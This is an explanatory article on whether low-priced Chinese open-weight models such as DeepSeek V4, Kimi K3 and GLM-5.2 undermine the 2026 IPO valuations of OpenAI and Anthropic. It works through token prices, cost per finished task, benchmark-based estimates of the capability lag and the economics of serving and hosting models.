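# Cheap Chinese AI models and the stock-market valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic

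## The July 2026 argument and how AI models are sold

OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, are the leading American sellers of large language models, AI systems that write text and computer code on request. In the summer of 2026, both were preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Private investors had most recently valued each company at more than $800 billion. Meanwhile, several Chinese developers were offering nearly as capable models for a fraction of the price. On 27 July, Constantin (2026) argued in *Thrift-maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk*, an article for the technology news site The Next Web, that American companies were endangering the two companies' valuations by mixing the cheaper models into their work.

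The article drew on two reports from the preceding days. Its prices came from Gordon's *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (2026), a feature in Fortune. The mood it described came from a Wall Street Journal report, as did the name for that mood, "thrift-maxxing", a play on "tokenmaxxing", the earlier habit of competing to use as much AI as possible. According to a commentary on the Journal's report, State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026), the reporters Angel Au-Yeung, Katherine Bindley and Tina Li found that companies were keeping their OpenAI and Anthropic contracts but sending cheaper work to lower-priced models, some of them Chinese.

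OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic makes the Claude models, including Fable 5, which Gordon judged to be perhaps the most powerful model on public sale that July. There are four main Chinese companies. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab backed by a hedge fund, surprised the industry in early 2025 with models that matched American ones and that it said it had trained on a very small budget. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models and unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models and is already publicly traded. Alibaba, the internet and e-commerce group, makes Qwen.

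Laid out step by step, the July argument runs as follows:

1. Chinese models cost far less than American models of similar ability.
2. US companies are therefore moving some of their work to Chinese models.
3. To keep those customers, OpenAI and Anthropic have to give ground on price.
4. Lower prices make the two labs worth less than the valuations they are carrying towards their IPOs.

The steps in the argument come from different people, and the evidence for them is uneven. Gordon gathered the prices and several of the named examples of companies that switched, including the crypto exchange Coinbase and the delivery company DoorDash, but made no claim about any IPO. The claim that the labs were already making concessions on price is Constantin's own interpretation. It relies on Marty Kausas, chief executive of the customer-support company Pylon, who estimated that one supplier had given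 Pylon about $1.6 million of free usage in 2026, and two others $65,000 and $10,000. Constantin did not name the suppliers, so the story does not establish that the $1.6 million came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Free usage also lowers only a lab's effective price, which is what the customer pays after discounts and credits, and not its list price, which is the published rate.

Constantin attributed the claim about valuations to the Journal and gave no figure for it. The market evidence in the same passage is the fall in Nvidia's shares after the K3 launch, which cut the company's value by almost $600 billion. But Nvidia sells chips, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares. Gordon's feature includes a closer parallel in Z.ai, which sells models and whose share price fell 40% in the two days after K3 appeared. Even this fits the argument poorly, because K3 was more expensive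 than Z.ai's model. Investors were reacting mainly to a rival's better product.

### The assumption behind the valuations

The CNBC reporter Deirdre Bosa had made much the same argument in May, about two months before The Next Web ran it. As Drecksler (2026) summarised her case in *CNBC’s Deirdre Bosa argues cheap Chinese AI could derail OpenAI and Anthropic’s*, valuations above $800 billion assume that the two labs will keep both their market share and their pricing power, which is the ability to keep prices up, or raise them, without losing customers.

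A lab's revenue from selling access to its models is roughly the number of tokens (the units of text in which models are billed) that all customers consume, times the lab's share of them, times its effective price per token. If a rival offers a nearly equal model at a much lower price, the lab can hold its price and lose share, or cut its price and keep its share. Either way, it earns less from the work it already has. Only growth in total token consumption can make up the difference, and the labs' defenders base their case on that growth.

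*OpenAI and Anthropic face valuation test on the eve of going public*, a longer account of the May argument, reports the view of a person familiar with OpenAI's thinking that each new model had brought a jump in usage, that freely downloadable models were useful for low-risk tasks without eating into the core business, and that pricing pressure was not among OpenAI's ten biggest concerns. The account ends with the obvious question of how much core business remains if low-risk tasks make up most of companies' AI use. Neither side gave a figure for this.

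In March the common expectation was that AI prices would rise. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) quoted May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, predicting that the labs would go public and raise prices "because they have to". But by the end of May, Axios' *CEOs go bargain hunting for AI* (2026) described executives looking for cheaper models just as the labs approached record IPOs. It also noted that companies find it hard to leave a supplier after building their work around its system, and that the labs' revenue from business customers was still rising. Days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that corporate concern over cost was "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported his remark alongside the news that Anthropic had filed its first IPO papers.

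### How customers buy a model

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model recognises, such as a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Long words often take several tokens, and a token of English text averages about three quarters of a word.

Developers quote one price per million input tokens and a higher price per million output tokens. Input tokens are everything the customer sends, including instructions, documents and the earlier part of a conversation. Output tokens are everything the model generates. Apidog, a software vendor that explains Anthropic's price list, says this includes the reasoning the model produces before its answer. A customer who receives a 300-word reply may therefore pay for many more tokens than the roughly 400 in the reply itself.

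A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 15 cents on Fable 5: 10 cents for input, at $10 per million tokens, and 5 cents for output, at $50 per million. The same request costs about half a cent on DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at $0.435 and $0.87 per million. Fable 5 was about 29 times as expensive for this request, compared with 57 times for output alone, because the price gap is smaller for input and the request is mostly input. One model may also use many more tokens than another on a real job, so the cost of a finished task depends on more than the price per token.

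Customers buy access to commercial AI models in three ways, all of which appear on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Individuals and office staff mostly subscribe, paying a fixed fee with limits on use. Software developers pay by the token to use the API (application programming interface), which lets a company's own programs call the model. Businesses can also buy the model through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud platform where they already rent computing.

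How a customer buys access to a model can matter as much as which model it chooses. Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), ran 1,000 of them on a subscription at $200 per employee until Anthropic disallowed the arrangement. Its chief executive told the Journal that paying by use instead would cost around $100,000 a day, a remark that Constantin repeated. State of AI reports that Anthropic moved business customers to usage-based billing in April 2026.

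Token prices affect Anthropic more than OpenAI because Anthropic gets a larger share of its revenue from businesses, around 80% compared with around 40%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic face valuation test on the eve of going public*. Consumers on a monthly plan don't pay per token, so they have no token bill to cut by switching to a cheaper model.

Besides being cheaper than Claude and GPT, the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training until the model performs well. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private, so customers can use these closed models only through the developer or a platform it has authorised. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on the day Constantin's article appeared. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reported that the model has 2.8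 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, which is far too large for an ordinary computer, but any company that rents out servers could run it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its monopoly on serving the model. Other firms can host it and compete on price, and a large user can run it in-house. For that user, the only costs that matter are "GPUs and energy" (GPUs are the chips that do the computing), in the words of Ameya Kanitkar of the AI measurement company Larridin, whom Gordon interviewed. The fee for a closed model also has to help pay for research. An American company can run a Chinese open-weight model on American servers without sending any data to China. The licences are mostly permissive, but some have conditions. Willison notes that the one for Moonshot's earlier K2 required very large commercial users to display the model's name.

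### IPOs and valuations

A company that wants to list in the United States files a prospectus with the securities regulator that sets out its accounts and the risks to its business. It may file confidentially at first and publish the prospectus later. OpenAI and Anthropic both reportedly filed confidentially in early June, so outsiders argued about their revenue and margins in July without seeing the accounts.

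Before a company lists on the stock market, its valuation is the price per share that investors paid in the latest private sale, multiplied by the total number of shares. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, Axios reported, so the sale of about 7% of the company set the valuation for all of it. Anthropic was then on course for about $47 billion of revenue a year, which put the valuation at about 20 times annual revenue. The investors were paying mostly for revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned, so doubts about the prices it can charge in the future can lower its valuation even while sales are booming.

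The Daily Upside's *OpenAI, Anthropic Speed Toward IPOs Amid Growing Scrutiny of Token Payments* puts OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in March. Axios gave $730 billion, probably because only one of the figures includes the cash raised in the round. After a listing, the calculation is the same, except that the share price comes from daily trading and anyone can sell. The Daily Upside expected Anthropic to list as early as October and OpenAI in 2027. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reports that by mid-September Altman was calling a debut for OpenAI "ill-advised" while Anthropic pressed ahead.

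### A million words or a million tokens

The headline on The Next Web's page gives the cost of a million words as $50 from Anthropic and 87 cents from DeepSeek. The article's first line gives the same prices for roughly 750,000 words. The smaller word count is correct, because Gordon had written of one million output tokens, "roughly 750,000 words". The headline mistakenly replaced tokens with words.

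The labs' own prices bear Gordon out. Anthropic's rate card has $50 per million output tokens as the standard price of its top tier, and Kharisma (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*, working from Anthropic's documentation, confirms that Fable 5, the model on sale in July, cost the same. DeepSeek advertised V4-Pro at $0.87. A million words is about 1.33 million tokens, so the true cost of a million words was:

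- from Fable 5, 1.33 × $50, or about $67
- from V4-Pro, 1.33 × $0.87, or about $1.16

The mistake understates both costs by a quarter but does not change the ratio between them, which is a little over 57 to 1. Even the corrected figures are approximate, because each developer's models divide text into tokens differently. A million words of finished text would also cost more than these figures from either supplier, because the customer pays for reasoning too.

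The ratio is less reliable than the arithmetic. The 87-cent price began as a promotion, which the price tracker *Öffentliche LLM-API-Preise* recorded on 7 May as 75% off a list price of $3.48 until 31 May. DeepSeek kept the lower price through the summer, but by early September it was charging $1.98 for the same million tokens at off-peak hours and $3.96 at peak hours. Anthropic still charged $50 for Fable 5.1, so the ratio had fallen to about 25 to 1 off-peak and 13 to 1 at peak. The July figure also compares Anthropic's most expensive tier with one of the cheapest capable Chinese models. UBS analysts, whose estimates TechNode (2026) reported on the day Constantin's article appeared, found that Chinese API prices are often 10% to 20% of foreign ones, a ratio of between 10 to 1 and 5 to 1.

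## The price gap, per token and per finished task

The 57-fold ratio compares only output prices. Suppliers also charge for input, at a lower rate if it is cached, meaning that they have already processed the text and kept it in memory. The table gives all three list prices, in dollars per million tokens, for models on sale in July 2026. The Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card that took effect on 31 August, and the V4 prices come from DeepSeek's website. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, recorded Moonshot's prices the day after Kimi K3 came out. Gordon gave only an output price for GLM-5.2. The OpenAI entry is a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, whose prices the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), noted in the spring.

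| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Fable 5's output price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | – | $4.40 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.435 | $0.0036 | $0.87 | 57 |
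| DeepSeek V4-Flash | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | 179 |

Only DeepSeek's prices are dozens of times lower than Fable 5's. K3, the Chinese model that came closest to Fable 5 in ability, costs 30% as much. Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 5 is cheaper than K3 for every kind of token.

The price of cached input matters most for agents. An agent works through a job in many turns, and at each turn its software sends the model the whole conversation so far, so most of the input repeats text the model has already processed. Anthropic and Moonshot take 90% off the input price for these repeated tokens, while DeepSeek takes off 98% for V4-Flash and more than 99% for V4-Pro. Fable 5 is 23 times as expensive as V4-Pro for fresh input, but the difference in discounts makes it about 276 times as expensive for cached input. Anthropic also charges $12.50 per million tokens to cache text for five minutes, or $20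 for an hour.

Some customers pay less than these prices. Anthropic halves its rates for work that customers submit in batches. Customers can also buy access to DeepSeek's models from outside hosts. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* found one host selling V4-Flash at $0.18 per million tokens, compared with DeepSeek's $0.28.

### From tokens to finished tasks

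A company that wants a bug fixed or a report written cares about the total bill for the job. That depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds:

cost per finished task = (input tokens × input price + cached tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ success rate

The part in brackets is the cost of one attempt, and dividing it by the success rate adds the cost of the failures. A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, provided each attempt has the same chance of success and somebody notices each failure.

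In a hypothetical coding job at July prices, Fable 5 reads 40,000 uncached and 400,000 cached input tokens, writes 10,000 tokens, and succeeds 90% of the time. K3 uses twice as many tokens of each kind and succeeds 60% of the time.

- Fable 5: ($0.40 + $0.40 + $0.50) ÷ 0.9 = $1.44
- Kimi K3: ($0.24 + $0.24 + $0.30) ÷ 0.6 = $1.30

K3's list prices are less than a third of Fable 5's, but the finished job costs only 10% less. Extra tokens and failed attempts are less likely to cancel out a much larger price gap, such as V4-Pro's. Even if V4-Pro needed three times as many tokens as Fable 5 and failed half the time, it would finish the job for about 17 cents, roughly a ninth of Fable 5's cost.

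The formula leaves out people's time, which can reverse the ranking. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt, that adds $5 per attempt, and the finished job costs $7.00 with Fable 5, $9.63 with K3 and $10.17 with V4-Pro. Low token prices help most where software can check the result or where a wrong answer does little harm.

### Measured costs

Artificial Analysis runs many models through the same set of tests, its Intelligence Index, and adds up what each model costs to run. In June 2026 it rebuilt the index around agent work. The most heavily weighted tests were GDPval-AA, a set of office tasks (20%), Terminal-Bench, in which the model works through a computer's command line (16%), and banking scenarios (14%). Science questions, factual recall, long documents and scientific programming made up most of the rest. The company also began to publish a cost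 per task, which is the total cost divided by the number of tasks. The total counts cached tokens at their own price.

This measure covers only the part of the formula in brackets. It includes the cost of tokens spent on wrong answers but is not divided by the model's success rate, so it makes cheap models that fail more often look like better value than they are. Each cost is therefore more useful next to the model's score. The table combines the K3 launch figures with those in Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), both from 17 July. Words in brackets in the table are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

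| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per task | Fable 5's cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | Anthropic | 60 | $2.75 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | OpenAI | 59 | $1.04 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 | $0.94 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | Anthropic | 56 | $1.80 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.5 (high) | SpaceXAI | 54 | $0.31 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 (max) | Z.ai | 51 | $0.32 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (xhigh) | Meta | 51 | $0.26 | 11 |
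| GPT-5.6 Luna (max) | OpenAI | 51 | $0.21 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (max) | DeepSeek | 44 | $0.04 | 69 |

For DeepSeek, the 57-fold price gap per token widens to about 69-fold per task, or between 61 and 79 allowing for rounding to the nearest cent. DeepSeek's very low price for cached tokens probably explains much of this, since agent tests repeat a lot of input. But V4-Pro scored 16 points below Fable 5, so the two prices are for work of different quality.

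Among the stronger models, the Chinese ones have a much smaller price advantage. K3 cost about a third as much as Fable 5, in line with its list price, but only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher. GLM-5.2 was the cheapest model at its level until OpenAI and Meta released Luna and Muse Spark, which matched its score for less money. The first step of the July argument, that Chinese models cost far less than American models of similar ability, was true of DeepSeek but barely true of Moonshot and no longer true of Z.ai. Much of the price gap that alarmed investors was between Anthropic's top model and all other companies' models, including OpenAI's.

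K3's cost advantage disappeared on longer jobs. In AA-Briefcase, a private test, models produce spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups from large collections of files. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 cost an average of $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8, even though its tokens cost 40% less. K3 took 83 turns per task, against 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and needed 56 minutes, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5. It wrote about 120,000 output tokens per task, which cost $1.80 at list price. Input of some kind must have accounted for the other $8.77, more than four fifths of the bill. The July headlines gave only the output price, which is a poor guide to the cost of such a job. The quality of K3's work was second only to Fable 5's and well ahead of Opus 4.8's.

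The gap also depends on when and how someone measures it. In May 2026, before the index changed, running its ten tests cost $4,811 on Claude, $3,357 on ChatGPT, $1,071 on DeepSeek, $948 on Kimi and $544 on GLM. Fable 5 was not yet on sale, so the Claude figure is for an earlier model. Claude cost four and a half times as much as DeepSeek in those tests, but a month later Opus 4.8 cost about 45 times as much per task as V4-Pro. DeepSeek's 75% discount can explain a fourfold increase in the gap, if the May bill used the full list price. The new treatment of cached tokens and the new tests probably explain the rest.

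In November, *공모가 밑돈 앤트로픽⋯성장 공식 의심받나* (정, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site iNews24, reported newer averages from the same company: $3.15 on Fable 5, $0.86 on Kimi K3 and $0.03 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Fable 5 therefore cost 3.7 times as much as K3 and about 105 times as much as V4 Flash. Fable 5's average had been $3.25 in June and $2.75 in July with no change in its list price, so differences of 10% or 20% between dates mean little. By November, Anthropic was also selling a newer version, Fable 5.2, for 20% less per token.

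The V4-Flash figure stands out because that model had improved a great deal. Willison described a chart showing that V4 Flash 0731, at maximum reasoning, scored 50 for about $0.028 per task, while models of similar or lower ability cost ten times as much. November's three-cent figure probably comes from this version. If so, it may reflect old prices, because DeepSeek has since raised its rates for V4-Flash. The same tokens would now cost roughly five to eight cents off-peak and twice that at peak, which would still leave Fable 5 about 20 times as expensive or more.

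CAISI's cost test counted only tasks that both models solved, which avoids the problem of unequal success rates. It compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found to be close in both ability and price. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI used DeepSeek's undiscounted prices, which were exactly four times the discounted July prices. At the July prices, V4-Pro would have been between 65% and 88% cheaper on every benchmark, meaning GPT-5.4 mini would have cost about three to nine times as much. That gap is large but much smaller than 57-fold, because the comparison is with a small American model instead of the most expensive one.

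### How close the models are in ability

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested V4-Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used a method from school testing that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score on the same scale. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two: p = σ(θ − δ), where θ is ability, δ is difficulty and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. CAISI rescaled the scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a typical task were about 14 times as high.

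V4-Pro scored close to GPT-5.5 on well-known tests and far below it on others. It solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics contest, against 100% for GPT-5.5, and 74% against 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. On computer-security challenges, it scored 32% against 71%.

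In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Pro matched American models that were only two months old. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. It also ran the model on its own servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its set-up.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a somewhat better verdict, rating the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench it scored 42%, no better than V4-Pro, while Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

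#### Kimi K3

K3 came much closer. On the office tasks of GDPval-AA, where 1,000 points represents human performance, K3 scored 1,668, against 1,760 for Fable 5 and 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also ranked first in a test of automating work across business software. In Moonshot's own comparisons, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks but Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

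K3 did worse on other tests. In Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, its hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, was 51%, up from 39% for its predecessor K2.6. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint study by the British and American government testing bodies, found K3 well behind in computer security. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 also failed all 41 tasks that required it to take full control of a program, while the best models succeeded on about 20. Few companies buy a model for hacking, but the simulated attack resembles the harder kinds of agent work in that it is a long chain of dependent steps with little room for error.

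Observers disagreed about how far K3 trails the frontier. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that it had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put the lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess. He argued that Moonshot had run its benchmarks at maximum effort, using many more tokens than Fable or Sol typically needed, and that K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

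#### Measuring the lag in months

Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag between open-weight and closed models. The usual method is to find when a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to the Artificial Analysis index and found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. For K3, the method gives a lag of 37 days, because the first closed model to score 57 or more was Fable 5, released on 9 June. But Opus 4.8 had already scored 56, so if K3 had scored one point lower, the lag would have been measured from the release of Opus 4.8 or an even older model. The method also measures only past lags, not how long K3's successors will need to reach Fable 5's score of 60.

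Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. The gap was 8 index points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the group had estimated a lag of three months, so the lag had not shrunk.

The lag is longer on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put it at about seven months in September 2026 for reasoning from photographs about IKEA furniture assembly. For computer security, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. The British institute had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

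The newest overall estimate of the lag is near the short end of the range. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier in a comparison dated 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, also an open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so the Chinese developers are ahead of at least one large American company in open models.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, and the test's questions may end up in the training data. This helps explain why CAISI, which relies partly on private tests, estimated a lag of eight months for V4-Pro while Epoch AI's average was four.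 No developer has trained on a company's own documents and code, so they are more like a private test. The longer estimates are probably the better guide for unfamiliar and demanding work.

The effect of a three-to-eight-month lag on the labs' sales depends on whether customers need the newest model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, thinks many do not. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Work that only a closed model could do in spring can move to a cheaper supplier by autumn.

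Anthropic's accounts are evidence to the contrary. 정 reported that the company's prospectus attributes more than 80% of third-quarter revenue to Claude models released within the previous six months. Most of its revenue thus came from models that open-weight rivals had not yet matched or only just matched. But many customers move to the latest version when it costs the same as the old one, so some of that revenue came from work that an older or cheaper model could have done.

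## Why Chinese labs can charge less

To support itself from sales, a lab must charge enough per token to cover the cost of running the model (the serving cost) and a share of its research and training spending, and still make a profit. Chinese labs keep serving costs low, partly through the design of their models, and recover little of their research spending from customers. The two listed Chinese labs make no profit, and investors cover their losses. How much each of these factors contributes to low prices matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, because low serving costs are likely to last, but investors may stop funding the losses.

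### The cost of serving a token

The basic arithmetic is one division:

serving cost per token = hourly cost of the hardware ÷ tokens produced per hour

In early 2025 DeepSeek published figures that can be used to work out the cost of running its V3 and R1 models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one server with eight Nvidia H800 chips generated about 14,800 output tokens per second, and that DeepSeek assumed each chip rented for $2 per hour.

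- Hourly cost: 8 × $2 = $16
- Tokens per hour: 14,800 × 3,600 = 53.3 million
- Cost per million output tokens: $16 ÷ 53.3 = $0.30

The same server could process 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, for about 6 cents per million. Input is cheaper than output because the model processes many input tokens at once but generates output one token at a time.

The formula assumes that the hardware is always busy. If a server is idle half the time, each token costs twice as much. When demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved servers to research and training, and its newer off-peak discount presumably has a similar purpose.

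DeepSeek's whole system cost $87,072 a day. According to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*, the company put its theoretical revenue for the same day at $562,027. That is a profit of 545% on cost, or a gross margin of about 85% (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers). DeepSeek added that its real revenue was "substantially lower" because it charged for only some of its services. The calculation also leaves out the cost of research and training. Still, it shows that a Chinese lab's list price could be several times its serving cost.

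### Cheaper model designs

Since 2025 the Chinese labs have worked mainly on producing more tokens per hour. Their technical reports describe three main methods.

One way Chinese labs lower their costs is to use only a small part of the network for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The computing needed per token depends roughly on the number of active parameters, not the total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's report on its V4 models, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for V4-Pro, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active for any one token. V4-Flash uses 13 billion of 284 billion. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of 2.8 trillion, according to Moonshot's model card, with 16 of 896 experts chosen for each token and two more always on.

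These figures allow a rough check on DeepSeek's prices. R1 had 37 billion active parameters. If serving cost is proportional to active parameters, R1's 30 cents per million output tokens becomes about 40 cents for V4-Pro and 11 cents for V4-Flash. In July, DeepSeek charged 87 and 28 cents, respectively. Newer chips and longer texts would change these estimates, but the estimates don't suggest that DeepSeek was selling below serving cost.

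The inactive experts still take up memory, because the next token may need them. This is why Moonshot's launch announcement recommends running K3 on 64 or more linked chips. A company with a few hundred requests a day could not keep such a cluster busy, so only companies that serve many customers at once can get the low cost per token.

Both labs also store numbers less precisely. K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up four bits each, so they need about 1.4 terabytes instead of 5.6 at the common sixteen bits. Chips spend much of their time moving weights out of memory, and weights stored in fewer bits move faster.

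The third method concerns attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier token and keeps a record of them all, called the key-value cache. Over a long document or agent session, that record can dominate the cost.

DeepSeek shortens the record, or cache, that its model keeps of earlier text. Some layers of V4 merge every few tokens into one entry, score the entries for relevance and read only the best ones. Other layers merge much longer stretches and read all of the resulting entries. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computing per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. DeepSeek says the cache is about 2% of the size a common older design would need. The company can also keep cached text on disk, which helps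 explain how it could charge less than 1% of the normal input price for repeated tokens.

In 69 of K3's 93 layers, Moonshot instead uses Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing record with a memory of fixed size. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another developer's model, explains the procedure. For each new token, the model looks up what its memory holds under that token's key, compares this with the new value and writes only the difference, while old information gradually fades. A fixed memory has to lose some detail, so K3's other 24 layers keep full attention.

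The savings have continued since July. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), published in September, describes a model that activates 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. Agents read far more than they write, so this design saves the most money on agent work, which runs up the largest bills.

DeepSeek and Moonshot publish these methods, so other labs can use them. The AliceAI developers adopted Moonshot's attention mechanism after it beat a rival version in their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size or design of their leading models, so outsiders cannot say how much more those models cost to run. Both companies may well use similar methods already. The methods explain why V4-Flash can sell for cents, but they do not explain as well why Fable 5 costs $50.

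### Electricity, chips and export controls

Gordon lists cheap power among the reasons for China's low prices, but it has little effect on the cost of a token. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts, which costs about $1 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In DeepSeek's example that is a sixteenth of the hardware rent, so halving the price of electricity would cut the cost of a token by about 3%. China's main advantage in power is probably that developers can add data centres more easily there than in the United States, which Gordon also mentions.

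Chinese chips could matter more. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Gordon that the price of one Nvidia chip buys ten from Huawei or another local maker. But a chip at a tenth of the price saves money only if it produces more than a tenth as many tokens, and it must produce considerably more than that to cover the extra power and networking. Chen gave no figure for output. There are signs that the chips are good enough to use. DeepSeek tested part of its V4 software on Huawei's Ascend processors as well as on Nvidia's, and the delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

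A popular argument is that American export controls lowered prices by forcing Chinese labs to be efficient. Fortune (2026) reported that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum that the lab could not simply add computing power. "That forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency," she said. This is a plausible account of where the labs put their effort, though Zhang has an interest in promoting it. American labs also save money when a model needs less computing.

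U.S. export controls directly raise Chinese labs' serving costs by barring them from buying Nvidia's best chips. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares the cost of running R1 on two generations of Nvidia hardware. At 54 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.59 on the older H100 and $0.082 on the newer GB200, or 86% less. American hosts can buy the best chips and run efficient Chinese models on them, so the United States may be the cheapest place to run a Chinese model.

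### Competing hosts

Other companies can host an open-weight model without having to recover the cost of the research behind it, so its developer has little power to add research costs and profit to the price. If one host charges well above its serving cost, another can undercut it and still make money. In theory, this continues until the price just covers the serving cost and an ordinary return.

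The market for hosting a model can be crowded. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of AI agents on computational biology, ran GLM-5.2 through OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to hundreds of models. Five hosts supplied the answers: Fireworks, Baseten, Nebius, Together and Chutes.

Competition has not yet driven prices down to cost. Sacra's *DeepSeek's cache-driven API advantage* puts gross margins at about 50% for Fireworks and 45% for Together, two American companies that host these models. If the investment researcher's estimates are right, the hosts charge about twice their direct costs. An American host gains nothing from building up a Chinese lab's market share, so its willingness to sell these models at low prices is better evidence that the prices cover serving costs without a subsidy than any statement from the labs.

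It also means that the price pressure does not depend on the labs' survival. If Z.ai ran out of money, hosts would still offer GLM-5.2 at the same price. But Z.ai would release no successors, and the model would gradually fall behind the best models.

#### Moonshot's licence

Moonshot has kept some of its pricing power through K3's licence. Anyone can run the model internally for free, but a company that sells access to it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates passes $20 million in any twelve months. This applies to every large cloud company and most serious hosts. Seven providers were offering K3 on OpenRouter the day the weights came out, most at Moonshot's own input price of $3 (Willison, 2026).

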